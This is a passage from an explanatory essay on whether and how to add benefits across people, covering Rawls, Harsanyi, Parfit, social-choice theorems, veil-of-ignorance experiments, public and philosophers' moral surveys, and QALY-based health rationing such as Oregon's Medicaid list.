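Even a complete refutation of maximin as a rule for uncertain choices might not refute Rawls. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he wrote that this rule and maximin as a standard of fair distribution are "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the standard that don't depend on the rule. But if we have independent reasons to put the worst off first, we no longer need the veil of ignorance to justify doing so.

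Not all critics of Rawls's original argument become utilitarians. In *Minimizing maximin*, Hubin (1980) argues that Rawls failed to show that maximin is the only rational way to choose behind the veil. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the result as a standoff, in which the case for maximin isn't compelling but the sum of well-being is only one of many formulas that morality might require us to maximize.

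In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) thinks it is a mistake to treat the dispute as a technical question about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls designed his veil to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Harsanyi's own text supports this reading, since he says in a footnote that equal chances can represent the "purely moral principle" that everyone's interests deserve the same weight to begin with. If so, the equal chances are a moral assumption built into the thought experiment, like Rawls's ban on guessing, rather than a description of what an ignorant person should expect.

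Harsanyi's choosers would also have to agree about how good it is to be each person. He argues that they could in principle, because the same psychological laws govern everybody. If you had my genes and my history, you would presumably want what I want, as much as I want it. So two observers who knew these laws perfectly would make the same comparisons. They might be able to use the laws to explain why Ann hates noise and Bob doesn't mind it, but it is less clear that they could use them to measure Ann's and Bob's feelings on one scale.

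Some people reject the veil because of the rules it would produce. Suppose someone can save five people only by killing a sixth. Anyone with an equal chance of being each of the six would choose a rule that permits the killing, since it raises her chance of survival from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. Muñoz notes Kamm's objection that the veil seems to exclude principles that even Taurek's critics accept, such as the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is harder to justify harming someone as a means than causing the same harm as a side effect. A person who accepts that doctrine has no reason to give the veil priority over it.

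### Parfit's claim that three theories converge

Parfit tried to show that the main moral theories agree without hiding anyone's identity. In *On What Matters*, published in 2011, he compared three tests for moral principles:

- A Kantian test, on which people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
- Scanlon's test, on which they should follow the principles that no one could reasonably reject.
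- Rule consequentialism, on which they should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

Philosophers usually treat Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism as rivals. Parfit thought that, suitably revised, they lead to the same principles, and he compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

Parfit's argument starts with the principles that would make things go best. By "best" he means what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, so everyone has an impartial reason to choose these principles. Some people would do better under other principles and so have a personal reason to prefer those. Parfit claims that this personal reason is never strong enough to make choosing the best principles irrational. For example, someone could rationally give up her own life to save five strangers,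 even if she could also rationally refuse. Any significantly worse principles would burden somebody who had neither a personal nor an impartial reason to choose them. So the best principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally choose. Parfit then argues that nobody could reasonably reject them, because people would have stronger objections to any alternative.

The claim about personal reasons is the easiest to doubt. Most people can understand the sacrifice of the person who dies to save five strangers. But if the best outcome is the one with the largest total, Scanlon's technician may have to stay in agony so that millions can watch a match, and it is much less obvious that he could rationally choose a principle that requires this. Parfit can answer that letting him suffer wouldn't be best, but then he needs a view about adding up small benefits before he can make his argument.

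Scanlon, who wrote one of the commentaries printed with the book, did not accept the merger. He argued that someone might have good enough reason to bear a burden and still reasonably reject a principle that imposes it. Parfit's argument also relies on impartial reasons, which Scanlon's test excludes because it lets people reject a principle only on their own behalf. Parfit thought Scanlon should drop this restriction. The philosopher Susan Wolf, another commentator, doubted that unity was worth having. She thought the rival traditions express different values, and that a single theory may lose some of them.

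Scanlon's later view of adding up reasons is somewhat closer to utilitarianism, which helps Parfit. But even if the three tests converge completely, they don't settle whether Y or Z is better. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can agree to follow the principles that make things go best and still disagree about what "best" means. Parfit has a strong case that the theories are closer than their supporters think, but he mostly offers them an agreement on words and on the structure of the criterion.

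It also doesn't follow that people would actually agree. Scanlon thinks morality rests on facts about people's reasons, and he somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism" because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He even allows that some questions about reasons, and therefore some moral questions, may have no definite answer.

### Arrow's theorem

Economists approach the problem by listing conditions that people on every side might accept, and working out which criteria satisfy all of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow began this work by asking what a planner could do if she knew only how each person ranks the options. He assumed at least three options and required the planner to produce a complete, transitive ranking, whatever rankings people have. He also wanted it to satisfy two conditions:

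- Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the planner.
- Independence: the planner's ranking of two options depends only on what people think of those two.

Arrow proved that the only method that meets these requirements is to follow one person's ranking every time. This makes that person a dictator, so the method isn't impartial.

The planner can't learn from rankings, any more than from votes, how much anyone stands to gain or lose. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if she still can't compare one person with another. She would have to look at three options to find out that the difference to Ann between P and Q is twice the difference between Q and R, but independence lets her look at only two at a time.

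According to Ng, many modern economists reject comparisons of well-being between people. Arrow's theorem shows that without such comparisons, no acceptable criterion satisfies even the theorem's modest conditions.

### Comparing gains or comparing levels

The results improve once the planner can make some comparisons. d'Aspremont and Gevers keep independence and a slightly stronger form of the Pareto condition, and add anonymity, so names can't affect the ranking. The result then depends on which comparisons the planner can make.

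Suppose the planner can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their levels. Her ranking then has to stay the same if we add a fixed amount to all of one person's figures or subtract a fixed amount from them. For example, one option might put Ann at 4 and Bob at 0, and a second might put Ann at 1 and Bob at 3. If we subtract 1 from both of Ann's figures, the first option has Ann at 3 and Bob at 0, and the second has Ann at 0 and Bob at 3. Ann and Bob have simply swapped figures, so the two options are equally good. The original options, which both total 4, must therefore be equally good too. The same method works for any number of people and leads to the sum rule.

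Now suppose the planner can tell who is better off but not by how much. We can then change the numbers on the scale however we like, as long as we keep their order. Suppose a policy would raise Ann from 2 to 3 and lower Bob from 100 to 50. We can relabel 3 as 49 and 100 as 51, and keep 2 and 50. The policy now raises Ann by 47 and lowers Bob by only 1. Nearly everyone would call that an improvement, and the planner can't distinguish it from the original policy, so she must approve the original too. If she gives even modest priority to the worse off, she must give them absolute priority, because she can't tell large losses from small ones.

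Getting exactly leximin requires two more conditions. People whom a choice doesn't affect must not influence the ranking, and the planner must not adopt the reverse of leximin, which always favors the best off.

| What the planner can compare | Criterion that satisfies the conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing between people | One person decides everything |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | The sum rule |
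| Levels, but not gains and losses | Leximin |

Since the sum rule also satisfies the two extra conditions, the lists differ only in the kind of comparison they allow. So it seems people could settle the argument by agreeing on which comparisons are possible, because they would then have to accept the criterion that goes with those comparisons.

But most people think both kinds of comparison are possible, at least roughly. Under X, we can tell that E ends up worse off than B and that E loses more than B gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought it most natural to allow both once we allow either, and they left open which criteria would then meet the other conditions. The prioritarian formula also requires us to know where zero is. At *g* = 3, Z beats Y, but if we add 100 to everyone's level under every policy, Y beats Z, even though no gain and nobody's rank has changed. Prioritarians therefore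 have to say which kind of life has a well-being of zero.

The condition about comparisons is also partly a moral claim. Most utilitarians think it is possible to know who is worse off, but that being worse off makes no difference to the value of a benefit. A supporter of leximin can see that Bob would lose 50 points and still put Ann first. Many people who refuse to add claims, or who add only some, reject the demand for a transitive ranking, so they don't accept the theorems' starting conditions. The theorems make the disagreement more precise, but someone who dislikes what the sum rule implies can reject the condition that leads to it.

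### Agreement without a shared criterion

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of political justice, each for their own reasons. He no longer hoped that citizens of a free society would share one moral theory. A Catholic might accept religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls distinguished this consensus from a truce, which lasts only until one side becomes strong enough to win. If both groups have moral reasons to support religious freedom, neither will abandon it if it gains a majority.

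An overlapping consensus is agreement on a criterion only for a society's basic institutions. It works best for rights that nearly every theory supports. Agreement is harder to reach on a choice like the one between Y and Z, because utilitarians and supporters of leximin reach opposite verdicts from their own principles.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can settle a particular case, or a fairly specific rule, without agreeing on a deeper theory. He calls these incompletely theorized agreements. People can agree to protect an endangered species although some care about the animals and others about future medicines. Judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that a particular law violates it. This approach is sensible for courts, and it fits Harsanyi's impression that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would have similar practical results in most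 situations. But it fails when the theories recommend different things, which is when people most need a criterion.

Philosophers also disagree about whose agreement counts. Gerald Gaus thinks a moral rule is justified only if every citizen has enough reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the subject. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks some people unworthy of help could then block any duty to help them. Gaus sees this veto as respect for the person who disagrees, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people who need help. Scanlon's objection seems right, but if we count only reasonable objections to a rule, we need a moral view about what is reasonable before we can say what everyone accepts.

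### Bargaining and voting

People who can't agree on a verdict might bargain. Suppose each of the five can veto any change from the present. They would block X and Y, and A, B and C gain nothing from Z. But a lottery with a 15 percent chance of X, a 15 percent chance of Y and a 70 percent chance of Z improves everybody's prospects:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | +3.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +2.25 | +0.45 |

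The lottery includes X, even though X lowers the total, because B and C don't gain from either of the other options. All five could accept this lottery without sharing a criterion, though E might regret accepting it if X comes up. The agreement also depends on where the bargaining starts. If Y were already in force, A would have 40 points and would veto any change.

Arvan (2016), in *Rightness as Fairness*, makes negotiation part of morality. People behind his veil of ignorance must consider the possible interests of every human or animal that can feel, and they can't use probabilities. He uses this veil to derive principles of avoiding coercion, helping others and developing a fair character. When following these principles has downsides, those affected should negotiate what to do, with bargaining power as equal as possible. When they can't negotiate, as with animals, people have to imagine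 how a fair negotiation would end. Arvan claims that this reconciles several rival theories, and he denies that thought and debate alone can solve moral problems. Actual negotiation can give five people a decision they accept, but an imagined one can't, because people who disagree about Y and Z will probably imagine different endings.

Another proposal lets the theories themselves vote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a person unsure about morality should imagine a parliament, where each theory has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. A group could give each theory seats in proportion to its supporters. Suppose the headcount rule, the sum rule and leximin have one seat each:

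| Theory | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Headcount rule | X, Z, Y |
| Sum rule | Y, Z, X |
| Leximin | Z, Y, X |

Z beats X and Y by two votes to one. But two mild forms of prioritarianism, with *g* at 1 and 2, prefer Y, so if we give each of them a seat, Y beats Z by three votes to two. The members therefore first have to agree on how to divide up the theories and the seats. That may be easier than agreeing on a theory, but anyone who can work out the votes in advance will know which division favors their side.

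### What disagreement shows about moral truth

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral disagreement is evidence against objective moral truth. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he contrasted it with scientific disagreement, which he thought usually arises because people speculate from inadequate evidence. People's moral views seem to follow their ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way around. If there were moral facts, we would have to believe that some societies had perceived them and others had badly misperceived them. Mackie thought it simpler to suppose that there are no moral facts.

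Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, reply that many moral disputes come from factual mistakes, self-interest or religious teaching. Philosophers also disagree about whether Mackie's argument is sound, and he presumably didn't conclude that there is no right answer to that question. Parfit predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. His convergence thesis supports this prediction because, if true, it would show that some of the deepest disputes are less deep than they look.

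Neither the realist nor Mackie explains disagreement about adding benefits very well. People who argue about Y and Z have all the facts in the table, and none of these people is A or E, so the realist can't easily blame ignorance or self-interest. But Taurek and Parfit were both academic philosophers writing in English in the 1970s, and nothing obvious about their ways of life explains why only one of them counted lives. If people make morality, as Mackie believed, they could still adopt one criterion, as they adopt a constitution.

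Muñoz makes a narrower claim. He doubts that any neutral argument can settle whether numbers count, and adds that the question may be "ethically fundamental". His doubt is about what people can prove to one another, so one side might still be right. The failed arguments from equality support him, as do the veil and the theorems, because each depends on a premise that one side has reason to reject. But he calls his claim a conjecture because he thinks a few arguments might succeed. One of them, by the philosopher Leora Sung, relies on uncertainty about which moral view is true.

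Uncertainty can produce agreement about what to do in Taurek's case. A rescuer who saves the five does nothing wrong on Taurek's view or Parfit's, so she doesn't need to know who is right. Someone choosing between Y and Z has no such option, because the sum rule forbids Z and leximin forbids Y.

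## What surveys and experiments show about agreement

Harsanyi and Rawls each predicted on his own what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Since the 1980s, researchers have put volunteers in situations that resemble the veil to see what they choose. Others have surveyed philosophers and the public about cases where saving several people means harming one.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's income

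Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two of Rawls's predictions, that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle of distribution, and that they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported on 98 experiments of this kind, with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students read about four rules for choosing between distributions of income:

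- Maximize the lowest income, which was the experimenters' version of the difference principle.
- Maximize the average income, which was their version of Harsanyi's view.
- Maximize the average, as long as nobody falls below a floor that the group sets.
- Maximize the average, as long as the gap between the richest and poorest stays within a limit that the group sets.

The booklet included a sample problem with four distributions. The incomes are in thousands of dollars a year, and the averages assume that each class has the same number of people:

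| Income class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Maximizing the lowest income leads to distribution 4, and maximizing the average leads to distribution 1. A floor of $13,000 leads to distribution 3, and a maximum gap of $15,000 leads to distribution 2.

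After passing a test on the rules, most groups discussed which one should determine their own pay. In most versions, the students knew they would draw an income class at random afterwards. In other versions, they would earn money by correcting spelling mistakes, but they didn't know what the task was until they had a rule. The groups could propose other rules, and they talked for about 25 minutes on average before voting by secret ballot. If they couldn't agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random.

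Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters departed from the plan by stopping the discussion after five minutes and paying the students as soon as a vote failed. Including a few groups that decided by majority vote, 81 groups chose a rule. About 78 percent of them chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose to maximize average income without limits, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income.

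The floor was popular in every location, although Poland had a communist government at the time and the United States had Ronald Reagan as president. Under the same experimental conditions, all 14 North American groups and nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose it. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, list several successful replications, including one in Korea and the United States.

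The transcripts show why the floor appealed to people. Many students worried about poverty but also wanted a chance to earn a lot. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others argued that a high floor would make people lazy. This couldn't happen in most versions of the experiment, because the students drew their incomes at random. They were apparently thinking about real societies as well as their own pay.

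### How high the floor should be

Groups that agreed on a floor still disagreed about how high to set it. The average floor was about $11,300 in Florida, $10,300 in Manitoba, $11,000 in Maryland and $19,700 in Poland. Groups at the same university also differed, with a standard deviation of about $3,900 in Maryland.

These differences can change which distribution the criterion selects. In the sample problem, a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, which has the highest average, while a floor of $15,000 selects distribution 4, which is best for the poorest class. If we treat the points in the five-person example as incomes, a floor of 19 selects Y and a floor of 20 selects Z. The students therefore agreed on the structure of a criterion but not on a number that decides many of the hard cases, much as prioritarians agree on a formula without agreeing on *g*.

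The experiments are strong evidence against Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, at least when the choice is about income. Rawls later accepted that a reasonable view of justice could replace the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum, though he still preferred his own principle. The philosopher Richard Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, thought Rawls's arguments supported only insurance against disaster, much as people insure their houses against fire but don't spend everything they have on making the worst outcome slightly better.

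The results are weaker evidence against Harsanyi. He thought people would maximize average utility, but the experimenters offered them average income instead, which counts an extra dollar the same for rich and poor. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income helps them by the same amount. Then Distribution 3 in the sample problem, the one selected by a floor of $13,000, also has the highest average well-being. A student who voted for a floor might therefore have been a utilitarian who believed that an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one.

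Paulo and Pölzler raise a related objection on Rawls's behalf. His principles cover goods other than income, such as the social basis of self-respect, but most of the experiments use income to represent all of them. The students also knew their sex, race and family background, and the experiments hid only their future income from them. And the students said what they wanted for themselves, whereas Rawls asked what rational representatives of free and equal citizens would choose.

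Unanimity may also partly reflect compromise. A student who cared most about the poor and another who cared most about the average could both accept a floor and bargain over its height. Such agreement is still useful, because people who have to live together need rules they can accept. But unanimity doesn't show that the five students came to share one view of what makes a distribution right.

### Insurance or fairness

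Someone can choose an income floor because it is fair or because she is afraid of ending up poor. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) tried to separate these motives by varying how uncertain people were about their incomes. People's preferences about redistribution became more extreme as the uncertainty fell. Bjerk concluded that most people support redistribution as insurance against bad luck, although some participants didn't fit this pattern. If he is right, agreement behind a veil may not last once people learn their incomes.

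The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, however, found that people behind a veil of ignorance gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. The wish to insure themselves against ending up worst off can't fully explain that difference. Even so, only about 14 percent of the people in her experiment behaved as the difference principle recommends.

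### Equal chances in life-and-death cases

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley, but far fewer would push the person.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with over 6,000 participants, on whether a veil of ignorance changes such judgments. In the footbridge version, some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living with pushing and a 1 in 6 chance without it. They said what they would want for themselves, then judged the ordinary footbridge case. They were more likely to approve of pushing than participants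 who judged the ordinary case without this exercise.

The researchers found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a choice about self-driving cars and a donation of real money. In the donation, according to the careers website The Ladders, $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. People who had first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance were more likely to choose the charity that cured more people.

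One explanation is that any exercise with probabilities makes people more calculating. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment with 735 people about a car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people, which meant a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. Another group did nearly the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The first group later gave more utilitarian answers, so calculation alone doesn't explain the effect.

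These experiments test impartiality well, but they give less evidence about which impartial criterion people favor. Supporters of both the sum rule and leximin would save five people over one, in leximin's case because fewer people end up at the worst level. Both would also rather cure two people than one. The dilemmas test whether people will put the numbers ahead of other considerations, such as a ban on harming someone as a means or a preference for their own country. Someone who became more willing to push might still prefer Z to Y.

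The same is true of a later experiment about ventilators. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic about a 65-year-old who reaches a hospital moments before a 25-year-old. There is one ventilator, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Saving the younger patient adds 55 years of life, compared with 15 for the older one. It also means that the patient who dies has lived to 65 rather than 25, so someone who puts the worst off first would agree with the utilitarian.

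In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, participants were more willing to save the younger of two patients after imagining that they had a 50 percent chance of being either one. Older participants opposed this policy without the exercise but supported it afterwards. This veil-of-ignorance exercise therefore removed a disagreement that came from self-interest. It did so by having people compare the two patients' prospects, and someone who thinks that first come, first served is a matter of respect may deny that this is the right comparison.

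Paulo and Pölzler also point out that the known odds matter. In the footbridge case, a 5 in 6 chance of living makes pushing attractive. But people choosing a general rule for a society of 1,000 might weigh a 5 in 1,000 chance of being saved against a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. Allowing the push would still improve their odds of survival, but they may care more about living where nobody may push them off a bridge. Rawls wouldn't let his choosers assume any odds.

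### Helping the worst off or collecting the most

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a choice on which utilitarians and prioritarians are more likely to disagree. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who misunderstood the rules. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in most of the studies didn't know this. The participant chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which would either help the players with the worst fields or help those with the best fields so that the group collected as many trees as possible.

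Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose behind a veil. Those behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off in four of the five studies. The results are odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of that choice were behind the veil:

| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
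| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

For example, if 40 percent of the people who knew their field helped the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 percent did so behind the veil. The size of the effect is uncertain, especially in study 1, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6.

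The researchers also checked whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, each participant got a new field and chose again. In study 2, some people who had helped the worst off now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest. When they had a selfish reason to switch, 29 percent kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, and 33 percent if they hadn't.

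Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness drives the choices more than fear of risk. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. Political views mattered even less. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just told an assistant to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" will naturally mention fairness, whatever moved her to choose that.

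In study 5, which left out the verbal descriptions, people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than people who knew their field, so the wording can't be the only reason they did. But the veil had no significant effect on which principle people chose, although the sample was about as large as in study 1. The researchers think people may need a description in words before their moral reasoning affects their choice. Another possibility is that the word "disadvantaged" helped persuade people in the other studies.

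People's choices also depend on which options they are offered. Only one of 81 groups chose the difference principle when a floor was available, but most people behind the veil in the harvesting game preferred helping the worst off to collecting the most. These results are compatible because a person who wants a decent minimum and then as much as possible can't choose exactly that in the harvesting game, and may help the worst off as the closest option. The researchers suggest offering such mixed principles in future studies.

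### How far opinions differ without a veil

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Roughly a third accepted or leaned toward each of three broad theories: consequentialism; deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some philosophers favored more than one. These labels don't show where philosophers stand on much of the dispute about adding, since a consequentialist can support the sum rule, leximin or prioritarianism.

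The philosophers agreed more about particular cases. About 63 percent would divert the trolley, 13 percent would not, and the rest gave other answers. In the footbridge case, 22 percent would push and 56 percent would not. Most favored saving the five in the first case and most opposed it in the second, though they shared no theory to explain the difference.

The public shows a similar pattern. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three trolley cases. On average across countries, 81 percent accepted diverting the trolley and 51 percent accepted pushing someone in front of it. In the third case, where the trolley goes around a loop and one person's body stops it, 72 percent accepted diverting it. The order of acceptance was the same in every country, but the percentages varied considerably.

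In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in many Asian countries. Because the visitors were volunteers, even a sample this large can't show exactly what whole populations think.

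Someone who refuses to push may still care deeply about strangers. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published in 2018, measures the two attitudes separately. Five of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether people must make large sacrifices to help strangers. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater benefit to others. Among the general public, scores on the two parts were only weakly related. People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence, while those with stronger psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm.

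This supports the hope that people can agree to care about everyone equally, but gives less support to the expectation that such concern will lead them to the sum rule. A person could score very high on impartial beneficence and still reject Y because four people lose so that A can gain.

People come closest to agreement when they can save more lives without using anyone as a means. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, included a version of Taurek's choice in which a lifeboat can save either five people or one. The overwhelming majority of respondents sent it to the five. Taurek's view is clearly unpopular, but Parfit, Scanlon and Voorhoeve would all send the boat to the five as well. To find out which of them the public agrees with, a survey would have to ask respondents to choose between preventing one person's death and preventing smaller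 harms to many others, varying the size of those harms and the number of people who suffer them.

### What people accept and what is justified

Most of these answers concern imaginary cases, and people may want something else for themselves. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* summarizes six online studies in which participants approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. They wanted others to buy such cars, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. Participants agreed about which car is morally better, but each had a reason to let others take the risk of riding in it.

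Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which some people read only part of what would happen, while others read all the consequences of every option. The odds of sacrificing one person to save five were nearly 20 times higher among those who read the full description. That increase would turn an even split into a majority of about 95 percent.

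People's moral judgments also depend on whether they compare cases. People usually treat an intended death as worse than a death caused as a side effect when they judge the trolley and footbridge cases separately. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) asked people to consider the two cases together. Participants then tended to reject this distinction, and some adopted the utilitarian principle instead. It isn't obvious which judgments we should trust, because considering both cases may expose an inconsistency or distract people from a difference that matters.

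Versions of the veil have similar problems. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) tested veils based on Rawls and Harsanyi in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received information. Paulo and Pölzler describe another experiment that compared the veil with methods of making people impartial based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator and Scanlon's theory. Participants preferred substantially different distributions under each of the three methods, so a researcher's choice of method may influence the result.

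Frohlich and Oppenheimer nevertheless think that experiments can support claims about what is fair. In their view, a principle gains some ethical status if people with different backgrounds keep choosing it when they can't favor themselves. This seems reasonable as a claim about bias. If only rich students liked a principle, we might suspect that they chose it out of self-interest, but the floor was popular in both Warsaw and Manitoba, which makes that explanation less likely.

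But unbiased people can still be wrong. Paulo and Pölzler argue that agreement behind a veil is evidence for a principle only if the veil makes people more impartial and irrelevant details don't sway them. They also note that Rawls's failed prediction weakens his argument from the veil but doesn't refute the difference principle, which might have other support. A critic such as Kamm, who thinks the veil leaves out morally important facts, can accept all these experimental results without changing her view.

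Some philosophers reply that the public's answers don't count because ordinary people lack training in moral reasoning. Paulo and Pölzler doubt this, because the order and framing of cases also affect philosophers' judgments. If they are right, the PhilPapers figures need the same caution as the students' votes.

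## Health care: rationing treatment and spreading risk

A health service with a fixed budget can't pay for every treatment that would help someone, so officials have to decide which patients come first even if people haven't agreed on a criterion. Many of them start by adding up the health gains across patients.

### Quality-adjusted life years

The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and death counts as 0. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 therefore equal seven years in full health.

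The quality scores come from questionnaires in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on a five-point scale (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). Researchers convert the answers into one score with a "value set", which they build by asking members of the public to compare many states of health with perfect health. In August 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether England's National Health Service should fund new treatments, adopted a new value set. Lamb, writing for the drug industry's trade association, says treatments that extend life tend to look better value under the new set, and treatments that only improve its quality tend to look worse. Some patients may therefore gain or lose access to a drug because the scoring changed, even though their health did not.

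Suppose a £30,000 operation saves a patient's life and gives her 20 more years in full health. That is £1,500 per QALY. A £10 tube of cream cures a rash that would otherwise lower someone's quality of life by a tenth for about five weeks. Each tube produces about 0.01 QALYs, at £1,000 per QALY.

| What £30,000 buys | People who benefit | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 1 | 20 |
| Cream | 3,000 | 30 |

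A health service that buys the most QALYs per pound will pay for the rash cream first. It is applying the sum rule, under which it doesn't matter that nobody with a rash stands to lose anything like 20 QALYs.

A rich country would pay for both, since £1,500 per QALY is cheap. The ranking affects the patient only if the money runs out before her operation.

### Oregon's first list

Oregon tried to rank treatments this way for Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes. The state had refused to pay for a transplant for a child dying of leukemia, and CancerNetwork reports that the public outcry forced it to reconsider how it provided health care. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Oregon gave the job to a commission of five physicians, four members of the public, a public health nurse and a social worker.

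For its first list, in 1990, the commission compared each treatment's cost with its expected benefit, using an early form of the QALY. The list reportedly ranked tooth caps above surgery for appendicitis, which kills many people who go without treatment. To illustrate how this can happen, if a $40 tooth cap raises someone's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, it produces 0.32 QALYs at $125 each. If a $6,000 appendectomy produces 45 QALYs, each one costs $133. The money for one appendectomy would buy 150 tooth caps, which would produce 48 QALYs.

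Many people thought the ranking was absurd, probably because they were comparing one person's death with one person's bad tooth, whereas the formula compares a death with 150 bad teeth. But someone who understood this could still object, for the same reason that many people wouldn't let headaches outweigh a life.

The data were also poor. The commission's chair expected computerized figures to make the work quick, but he found that nobody had measured cost-effectiveness for most treatments. *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues) compared the 1990 list with published estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The list is therefore weak evidence about what the sum rule would recommend with good data. Good data would not necessarily remove the problem, though, because the figures for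 the rash cream are exact and still put a minor treatment above a life-saving one.

The commission changed its method and sorted treatments into broad categories by importance, using public input and its own judgment. Within each category, it ranked them mainly by their effect on health, and cost eventually became only a tie-breaker. The list that the Los Angeles Times described in 1991 had 709 entries, from bacterial pneumonia at the top to the treatment of babies born with little or no brain at the bottom. This method is closer to meeting the strongest individual claims first, since a cheap remedy no longer moves up the list just because the same money could help many more people.

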